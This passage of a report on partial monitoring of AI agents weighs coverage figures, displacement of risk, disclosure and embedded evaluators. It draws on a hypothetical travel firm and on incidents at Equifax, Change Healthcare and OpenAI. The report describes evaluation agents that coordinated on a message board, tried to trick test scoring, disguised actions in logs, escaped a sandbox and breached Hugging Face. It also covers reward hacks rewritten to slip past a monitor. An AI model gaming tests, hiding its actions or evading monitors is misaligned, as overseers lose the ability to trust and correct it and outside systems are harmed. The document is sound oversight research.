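Displacement alone makes monitoring worse than no monitoring only if the work that moves becomes harmful enough per action. At Ostrey, if half the monitored work moved, each moved action would have to become more than 1.8 times as harmful.

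The Mexican tracker study gives a rough idea of how much might move. A 48% fall that amounts to 119 thefts implies about 248 thefts a year without the tracker. The 22 displaced thefts are about 9% of these. The table shows what would happen if 9% of the work in Ostrey's monitored channels moved, and if each moved action became as harmful as an average action in its new channel:

| Where the work goes | Harm per action, compared with before | Total harm at Ostrey if 9% moves | Share that must move to cancel the benefit |
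|---|---|---|---|
| A channel with the same risk | 1 time | 71 | 100% |
| Office assistant | 3.3 times | 79 | 26% |
| Staff-installed agents | 14 times | 118 | 6% |

Crime research is therefore reassuring about how much activity moves, but less so about how much harm it does after moving. A thief who steals the same model of car in another state probably does similar harm there, but a coding task may become much more dangerous when it moves to an agent that staff installed themselves.

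The figure of 14 times is probably too high for routine tasks. But staff who want to avoid a monitor are more likely to move the tasks it would flag, and these may be among the most harmful. If those tasks already did five times as much harm as an average monitored action, they would need to become only 2.8 times as harmful to reach the 14 times in the table.

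## Three incidents in which safeguards covered part of a system

Studies of brakes, flight simulators and pollution monitors each test one step in the argument that partial monitoring can backfire. A single incident can provide evidence on every step if investigators established what a safeguard covered, what people believed about it, whether that belief changed a decision and what would probably have happened without it. Official inquiries into data breaches at Equifax in 2017 and Change Healthcare in 2024 answer some of these questions. The record is fuller for a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. All three cases drew attention because something had gone badly wrong, so they do not show how often incomplete safeguards prevent harm.

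### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a website where people could dispute errors in their credit records. On 13 May 2017 attackers entered through a flaw in the website's software. They remained for 76 days and took personal data about roughly 148 million people. Equifax had a device that could decrypt the website's traffic and inspect it for signs of an attack, but the device's digital certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic went through uninspected. When staff installed a new certificate on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

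The majority staff of the House Oversight Committee found in *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) that the device had been inactive for 19 months. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, wrote in *Data Protection* (2018) that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. These dates conflict, so even afterwards it was unclear when inspection had stopped. The House staff also counted at least 324 expired certificates across the company, 79 of them for devices that monitored highly important parts of the business. Measuring coverage by counting installed devices would have included these devices.

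Some people at Equifax knew about the problem. The House staff cite an internal record from January 2017 noting that inspection devices lacked certificates, which limited the company's ability to see web-based attacks. But the two reports do not establish that anyone relaxed another precaution because they thought the device was working.

A software scan comes closer to a case of false assurance that changed a decision. On 9 March the security team told staff to repair the flaw within 48 hours. Richard Smith, who was chief executive during the breach, told a House subcommittee in October 2017 that the team ran scans on 15 March that should have found any vulnerable systems but missed the flaw. A clean result may have persuaded the team that the repairs were complete. However, GAO reported that the instruction went to an out-of-date list and did not reach the people who needed to install the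 repair. The flaw might therefore have remained even if nobody had run a scan.

Equifax's inspection device was no use while its certificate was out of date, but it revealed the breach once staff renewed the certificate. Equifax would have been better off without the device only if having it discouraged staff from making another check that would have found the attackers sooner.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

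Change Healthcare processes medical claims and payments for much of the American health system. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to log in to a portal that gave remote access to the company's desktops. Nine days later they released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The breach exposed data about roughly 190 million people.

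Andrew Witty, then chief executive of the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate Finance Committee on 1 May 2024 that the portal lacked multi-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone. Company policy required this check on systems accessible from outside. Witty said UnitedHealth was still investigating why this server did not have it. UnitedHealth had been upgrading Change's older technology since buying the company in 2022.

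A login check controls access and does not monitor for harmful actions, but its coverage can mislead people in the same way. A firm that protects 99 of its 100 portals has 99% coverage by count. If a stolen password works on every portal and attackers can try them all, they can get in through the unprotected one, and the other 99 checks may stop almost nobody.

The policy may have led senior managers to believe that every portal had the check. Witty's testimony fits that explanation, since he could not say why this server was an exception. But managers might equally have known about the gap and left it for a later stage of a long upgrade, and the testimony does not link any particular decision to a belief that every portal had the check.

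Removing the check from the other portals would not have helped, because the stolen login would still have worked at this one and other stolen logins might then have worked elsewhere. Partial protection could have made matters worse if it had diverted the attackers from a less damaging target or led the company to neglect another precaution, such as limiting what users could reach after logging in. Witty's testimony contains no evidence that either happened.

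### What OpenAI monitored

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs that agents were acting against people's intentions. Another AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, the "less than 0.1%" that Charnock and colleagues cite, came mainly from custom or local set-ups, and OpenAI said it was working to cover it too.

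The figure covered only coding, but OpenAI also runs agents in evaluations, which test what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitors covered many training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding use before July, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. The company does not explain why it now describes its coding coverage less precisely than it did in March.

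Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what the figure would have been if it had included evaluation traffic. If that traffic had been a tenth as large as coding traffic and entirely unmonitored, the figure would have been about 91% instead of 99.9%.

The evaluations had no monitor that read the agents' reasoning, but a cybersecurity tool did look for signs of intrusion in OpenAI's research network. It raised alarms both before and after the attack.

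### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Most seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code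 on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The risk was concentrated in tasks that OpenAI could have identified beforehand. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a monitor that read only the runs on them would have covered most of the tasks discussed there. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

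### Earlier warnings and the restart

OpenAI's two accounts describe several occasions on which staff or security tools noticed that something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
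| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, which agents had taken over | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the evaluation that day |

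The responders on 27 June traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the message board. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have trusted the sandbox to contain it. They could also easily have dismissed the alarm as part of the test, because a test of hacking skill produces activity that looks like hacking.

The response on 5 July was more thorough. OpenAI paused several evaluations while staff fixed the weakness they had found in one piece of software. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. One team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June, but the leaders in charge did not know about it or understand its importance. They did not recognise that agents had learned to work together.

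The repair did not last long. The earliest runs METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows an agent back on the public internet roughly three hours later, at 00:06.

Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. This is good evidence that, nearly a week after the breach began, people at OpenAI did not suspect their own agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings.

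Even the alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The link became clear only when the two companies compared OpenAI's records of the agents with Hugging Face's records of the intrusion.

### Whether another monitor would have prevented the attack

OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI is counting back from that time, the alert would have come by early on 10 July, before the agents found and shared 14 Hugging Face logins that morning. Staff would have had time to prevent the intrusion.

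The claim is plausible because many agents stated their intentions in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. A monitor that reads such text would not have to infer much.

But the incident is an easy test for the new monitor. OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate in its statement, which matters when tens of thousands of agents are practising attacks. METR did not check the claim because its work did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned improvements.

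Someone also has to act on an alert. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not stop the run. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included the security monitoring tool's own credentials.

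OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An alert on 10 July would probably have been early enough under this rule, but under the earlier practice it might have had no more effect than the alert on 27 June.

### The missing 10% of agent activity

METR estimated that the transcripts it received contained "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. This estimate describes how complete the investigators' records were afterwards, not how much of the activity OpenAI had monitored. The chain-of-thought monitor covered none of it at the time.

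To make the estimate, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and had AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. The search found it for 93 messages. Another six seemed to come from agents whose transcripts METR had, but the action was missing, and one message had no match. The agents in the collection were therefore responsible for nearly all the messages, but parts of their records were missing because some transcripts ended early and others lost activity when an agent's computing environment restarted.

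On their first two visits, the investigators worked with a smaller set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR discovered the shortfall by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. It warned OpenAI that important events might be missing, and OpenAI then supplied the larger collection.

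Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators also could not query the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR found unreliable. METR's account is strong evidence of what the agents did on the message board, but it cannot establish why OpenAI's managers made their decisions.

Transcripts can also be inaccurate. METR estimated that at least 7% of the transcripts it studied contained an action that an agent had successfully disguised as something else. The cases it found were all small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but METR could not rule out tampering that left no trace. A monitor that relies on transcripts therefore needs an independent record to check them against.

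### Whether the 99.9% figure made anyone less careful

The record shows that monitoring had a serious gap despite a high coverage figure, and that staff discounted warnings. It does not establish that the figure made anyone less careful, because OpenAI's accounts do not mention anyone citing 99.9% coverage as a reason to leave the evaluations unmonitored or to restart them on 7 July.

The figure may have had a milder effect, leading people to concentrate on the small gap they could measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. When OpenAI said in March that it was working to close the gap in its monitoring, it meant the last 0.1% of coding traffic. The July evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitoring, but the figure did not include them. However, OpenAI may have been planning to monitor evaluations too, and may have started with coding because its staff used coding agents so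 widely.

Evidence also suggests that executives knew about the lack of monitoring. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

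Marcus attributes the decision to greed. Whatever the motive, this account suggests that the executives knew about the gap and accepted it, rather than being misled by a coverage figure, so a lower figure might not have changed their decision. But the account comes from unnamed employees and messages the newspaper saw, and it doesn't establish whether the executives thought the gap unimportant because they trusted other safeguards.

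There is also no sign that OpenAI would have been safer without the coding monitor. It could have run the evaluations in the same sandbox while knowing less about its coding agents. The monitor would have done net harm only if, without it, OpenAI would have monitored the evaluations, delayed them or responded sooner to the warnings. Internal discussions from before and after March might show whether the figure influenced any of those choices.

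### Whether trust in the sandbox justified turning off other safeguards

The sandbox is a more likely source of false assurance than the coverage figure. In its first public account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said it had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses for public models. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and refusals to attack would have hidden that. OpenAI presumably considered this acceptable because the environment was isolated. Few companies would knowingly let agents practise hacking with reduced safeguards and an open internet connection.

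This resembles risk compensation, because OpenAI took a risk it would probably have avoided without the sandbox. Taking such a risk can be reasonable if the new protection is at least as good as the ones it replaces. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that this standard was hard to meet. When the company gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for public products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100.

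Suppose that 100 agents would break into outside systems if OpenAI used neither protection. With only the public instructions and software, about one would. A sandbox alone that contained 95% of attempts would let five succeed, and it would have to contain more than 99% to be the better protection. If OpenAI used both, and the two failed independently, the expected number of successful break-ins would be 0.05.

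These figures are illustrative, and the hundredfold reduction comes from preliminary experiments run after the event. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents in the original test. Without it, outsiders cannot fully judge how much difference better instructions would have made.

The purpose of the test justified turning off only some of the safeguards. Filters that block hacking requests would have prevented the models from attempting the tasks. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning does not stop the agent from attempting them, although a model that knows about the monitor might behave differently. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in tool-use evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It evidently believes it can still measure what models can do while monitoring them this way.

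The need for an accurate test therefore does not explain why OpenAI left this monitor out. Trust in the sandbox might explain it, but so might cost or pressure to release models on time. OpenAI says the reason is that it had historically focused its monitoring on coding, not research.

Trusting the sandbox was also more reasonable in April than in July. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, which gave staff some reason for confidence. But by the end of May a team had seen agents reach the internet, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had taken control of a service inside the research environment. Fixing the known weakness closed only one way out, and since agents had already found more than one weakness within a few weeks, OpenAI had good reason to expect them to find another.

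The message board made the sandbox weaker than a test of individual agents would suggest. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If one escapes, probably few or no others will as long as the agents are isolated from one another, but if it can post its method where the others will read it, hundreds may follow.

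Other developers besides OpenAI had this kind of problem. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

It is harder to decide whether OpenAI would have been better off with no sandbox. Without one, it would probably not have run ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and this attack would not have happened. In that sense an imperfect sandbox may have been worse than none, just as monitoring could raise total harm at Ostrey if its board approved agents only because the firm could monitor them. Without a sandbox, though, OpenAI would also have known less about its models' hacking ability when it chose safeguards for public release, and weaker safeguards might have led to other attacks.

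On 7 July, besides running the test as before or abandoning it, OpenAI could have kept the sandbox and delayed the restart until a monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. The company already had such a monitor for coding, though adapting it to a test in which agents are supposed to attack things might have taken time.

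## How to report and extend partial coverage without misleading people

OpenAI disclosed that its 99.9% figure described internal coding traffic, but readers could not tell what other agents the company ran or whether it monitored them. A firm that monitors only some of its agents can prevent this kind of misunderstanding by publishing a few more facts alongside the percentage.

### What an accurate coverage statement contains

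Ostrey might tell its corporate customers that "80% of our agents' activity is monitored". This is true, but customers cannot use it to judge how safe the agents are. A more useful statement would be:

> In the first week of November 2026, we monitored all the actions our agents took in customer chat and the coding tool. Those actions made up about 80% of the agent actions we know of, but we estimate that the two channels account for only 30% to 48% of the harm our agents could do. We do not monitor our office assistant or the agents that staff install themselves. We have found 150 staff-installed agents and believe there are at least 30 more. When we planted 100 harmful actions in the monitored channels, the software flagged 90, and staff read 85 of those alerts and stopped 80 of the actions in time. They usually responded within ten minutes.

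For many readers, the list of unmonitored channels is more useful than any percentage. A customer whose travellers' passport details pass through the office assistant can see from the list that nobody is monitoring the assistant, which a coverage figure of 80% or even 40% would not show.

A coverage report includes test results because coverage alone doesn't show how well the monitored channels are protected. It also gives the monitoring delay, since ten minutes may be soon enough to cancel a refund but too late to recall an email. The report is dated because coverage changes as staff install more agents.

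The harm estimate is the least certain part. Ostrey gets its range by assuming that staff-installed agents cause half or twice as much harm as it estimates. A firm that cannot defend any estimate could instead list what its unmonitored agents can do, such as send emails or delete files.

The head of IT could attach the same statement to every internal report of "no alerts". The board would then know which channels the report covered, even after several managers had summarised it.

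### GovAI's recommendations for AI companies

GovAI proposes similar reporting for companies that develop AI and use agents in their own work. It makes five recommendations, most of which rely on synthetic attacks, the transcripts that companies write to test their monitors:

| What GovAI recommends | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Report the fraction of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Whether a whole type of use, such as evaluations, has no monitor |
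| Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human reviewers | Whether later filters discard attacks that the monitor flagged |
| Report the fraction of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Whether people recognise an attack when they read it |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Whether staff could still limit the damage |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to real ones | Whether the test results are likely to apply to real agents |

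Reporting coverage separately for each type of deployment also helps readers take harm into account. Ostrey would report 100% for customer chat and the coding tool and 0% for the other two channels. Readers could then weight the channels by their own estimates of harm, which they cannot do with a single total.

The recommendation about realistic attacks is the hardest to check, because detection rates depend heavily on how hard an attacker tries. Charnock and colleagues describe a test of the monitor that Anthropic uses during training to look for "reward hacks", which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of known hacks. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks, with access to the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks it tested fell below the threshold for severity. Anthropic considers the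 second test unrealistically difficult. Both results are informative. A company that published only the 90% figure would give readers little idea of how the monitor performs against an agent trying to evade it.

### Outside evaluators who work inside a company

Companies could publish all these figures and still get them wrong. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators check a company's safety practices from inside, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already station inspectors in the organisations they oversee.

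Embedded evaluators can test coverage directly by sending an agent's traffic through the live system to see whether the monitor records it. They can also read the rules that assign some traffic to cheaper monitors, ask staff which agents the rules leave out, and test whether an agent could make its own traffic bypass the monitor. In March 2026 a METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic found that changing one setting could do this. METR thought the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know the company's infrastructure.

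Charnock and colleagues count two embedded assessments up to August 2026: METR's work at Anthropic and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Both were small. The OpenAI visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic does not mention testing whether staff reviewed alerts properly. Findings can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their agents and monitors. Anthropic, for instance, fixed one of the gaps within 24 hours of METR finding it. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

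The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

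METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That assessment covered how much AI speeds up research, but a report on monitoring under similar terms could give readers a conclusion about coverage and little evidence to check it against.

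OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine training, evaluations and internal use, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September promise because each assessor gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its task needs. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

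These assessments could also create false assurance. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company announces only that a review took place, people may take this as evidence that its practices are adequate. Companies may also invite evaluators when they expect a good result, or prepare for a visit they know is coming, much as some American counties had cleaner air on days when monitors ran. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter that state whether redactions affect the conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that assessments may achieve little if the findings don't affect the company's decisions.

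### Which channel to cover next

An accurate statement doesn't by itself reduce the 60 units of expected harm in Ostrey's unmonitored channels. Suppose the firm can afford to extend its monitor to one more channel, with the same 80% detection rate:

| Next channel to monitor | Activity coverage afterwards | Harm-weighted coverage afterwards | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 95% | 65% | 48 |
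| Staff-installed agents | 85% | 75% | 40 |

Ostrey will be safer if it extends monitoring to the staff-installed agents first, although a manager who wants the highest activity coverage will choose the office assistant. Monitoring the staff-installed agents would remove 28 units of harm, nearly as much as the 32 that Ostrey now removes by monitoring 80% of activity. These agents take only 5% of the actions, so there is also less to review.

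Staff-installed agents would remain the better choice even if Ostrey monitored only the 150 it has found. If the other 30 do as much harm per agent, monitoring the known ones would remove about 23 units, compared with 20 for the office assistant. With every agent connected, the office assistant would become the better choice only if the monitor's detection rate on these agents fell below 57%. It could also be the better choice if connecting 150 different agents takes far more work than turning on one product's logs.

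### Ways to reduce harm without full monitoring

Ostrey could also restrict what staff-installed agents can reach, or block agents that nobody has registered. The table compares these choices under some illustrative assumptions:

| What Ostrey does about staff-installed agents | Assumption | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change in behaviour | 68 |
| Monitors the agents it knows of | 80% detection | 45 |
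| Restricts permissions | Harm from these agents falls by 60% | 47 |
| Blocks unregistered agents | All their work moves to the office assistant | 41 |
| Blocks unregistered agents | Half the agents evade the block | 55 |
| Restricts permissions and monitors known agents | As above | 38 |

Charnock and colleagues describe restricted permissions as a backstop for when monitoring fails, and recommend giving agents only the tools, data and credentials that each task needs. Staff-installed agents are hard to restrict because they usually use the employee's own access. Ostrey would have to give them separate credentials or reduce its employees' access.

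Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, disagree with people who think firms should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions assume a firm can predict how an agent will fail, and that monitoring is for the failures it can't predict. OpenAI's experience supports both restricting and monitoring agents, since its agents found ways out of a sandbox that the company had tested.

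Blocking unregistered agents would give Ostrey an inventory, and the firm could ask for a named owner at registration. But the firm's systems may not be able to tell an agent from the employee whose account it uses, and determined staff could move to personal devices. In the table, a block that half the agents evade does less good than restricting permissions. The block would probably work better if registration took only a few minutes and staff had an approved tool that did the job.

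Ostrey should also keep its older safeguards, such as the quarterly access review, until it has measured what the monitor catches. It could then drop an old check in a monitored channel if a test showed that the monitor caught at least as much of the same kind of harm. It should keep the old checks in channels the monitor doesn't cover.

### Matching monitoring to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen think firms should decide how closely to monitor each agent based on its risk. They argue that firms currently base this decision on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They want firms to record less detail about routine work and concentrate on agents that could do serious damage. For example, a firm would monitor an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meetings.

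*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, offers three criteria for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has to choose its tools and keep information between sessions. Ostrey's customer-chat agent handles fairly small sums, but a refund may be hard to recover. An office assistant that only drafts emails is much less risky than one that sends them.

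Risk is a better basis for decisions than activity, but it has to be judged correctly. Suppose Ostrey leaves the office assistant unmonitored because it mostly summarises documents and seems low-risk. If the assistant starts sending customers' details to the wrong people, the firm will have no records that reveal the mistake. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI companies, whose rules may accidentally send high-risk traffic to their weaker monitors.

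Random samples from every channel can reveal some of these mistakes. The office assistant takes 1,500 actions a day, so reviewing one in 20 would mean reading 75. If 1% of its actions were harmful, the sample would have a 53% chance of including at least one in a day and a 99% chance over a week. A sample would probably miss a single disastrous action, so a light automated check on all traffic is safer where one is available. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for one set of filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what it flagged.

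Ungoverned agents need a different rule because nobody has assessed their risk. Ostrey could treat every newly discovered agent as high-risk until someone has checked what it can access and agreed to take responsibility for it.

### What current rules require

The European, Californian and Illinois rules on AI do not require a company to report what share of its agents' activity or risk it monitors. The main US directive on federal computer inventories comes closest, but it does not require this either.

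The EU AI Act imposes most of its duties only on "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, whereas one that answers questions about baggage would not. The Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and organisations that use these systems must monitor how they operate. But these duties apply to each system separately, so a firm could meet them for every high-risk agent without calculating how much of its agents' activity it monitors. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

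Companies that sign a voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test their models, but those tests need not measure how much of a company's internal AI use its monitors cover.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Developers could include coverage figures, but the law doesn't require them. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the law. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers don't have to include a promise about monitoring coverage in their frameworks, but if they do, an auditor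 might check it. Neither law would apply to a travel company like Ostrey.

Binding Operational Directive 23-01, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2022, predates most AI agents. It required civilian federal agencies to search their networks automatically for devices every seven days and to check the devices they found for vulnerabilities every 14 days. Each search had to cover at least the agency's entire range of standard internet addresses (its IPv4 space). CISA also planned to collect data on how complete the checks were. The directive is close to a coverage requirement because it defines what agencies must count and makes them keep looking for what they have missed.

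The directive would still miss many AI agents. It excludes short-lived computing environments and online software that other companies manage, and agents often run in both. A complete list of laptops also doesn't show which agents are installed on them. Ostrey could adopt regular searches, but they would have to cover agents as well as machines.

### Objections to disclosure and wider monitoring

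A detailed coverage statement could show attackers, dishonest employees and AI models where nobody is watching. An agent with web access might find the statement, or a later model might learn it in training. "We do not monitor evaluations" is more useful to an agent planning to misbehave during an evaluation than "we monitor a random tenth of all sessions", because the agent cannot know which sessions the sample will include.

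This is a good reason to give different readers different amounts of detail. Ostrey's directors and auditors need to know which channels the firm does not monitor. In the public version, Ostrey could give the range for harm-weighted coverage and say that it has withheld the names of some unmonitored channels. Readers would not mistake 80% of activity for 80% of the risk, and attackers would learn less about where to look. Ostrey could name the channels once it began monitoring them. Secrecy is less useful when the people most likely to exploit a gap already know about it, as employees who install their own agents probably do.

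Wider monitoring also costs money. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying agents, which is already expensive. People also have to review the alerts, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres. If extra alerts overwhelm Ostrey's reviewers, wider coverage could prevent less harm than the firm's current monitoring.

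Privacy is a particular problem in the channels Ostrey does not yet cover. A monitor on the office assistant would read employees' emails and calendars, and one for staff-installed agents might have to run on personal laptops. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding in advance what to record, who may see it and how long to keep it. Ostrey might record only which tools the office assistant uses and where it sends messages, and open the full text only after an alert. That would protect employees' privacy, but the monitor would miss harm that shows only in the text. Where the records would be especially intrusive, restricting the agent's permissions may be better than monitoring it more closely.

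Customers or regulators who insist on complete coverage may delay monitoring that would already be useful. If Ostrey waited a year to cover all four channels, it would lose the benefit of its present monitor during that year. Waiting would be safer only if the side effects of partial monitoring outweighed that benefit. A customer could instead ask for an accurate coverage statement now and set a deadline for monitoring the remaining channels. Requiring complete coverage is more reasonable for an agent, such as one that controls a power grid, that could do intolerable damage with a single action.
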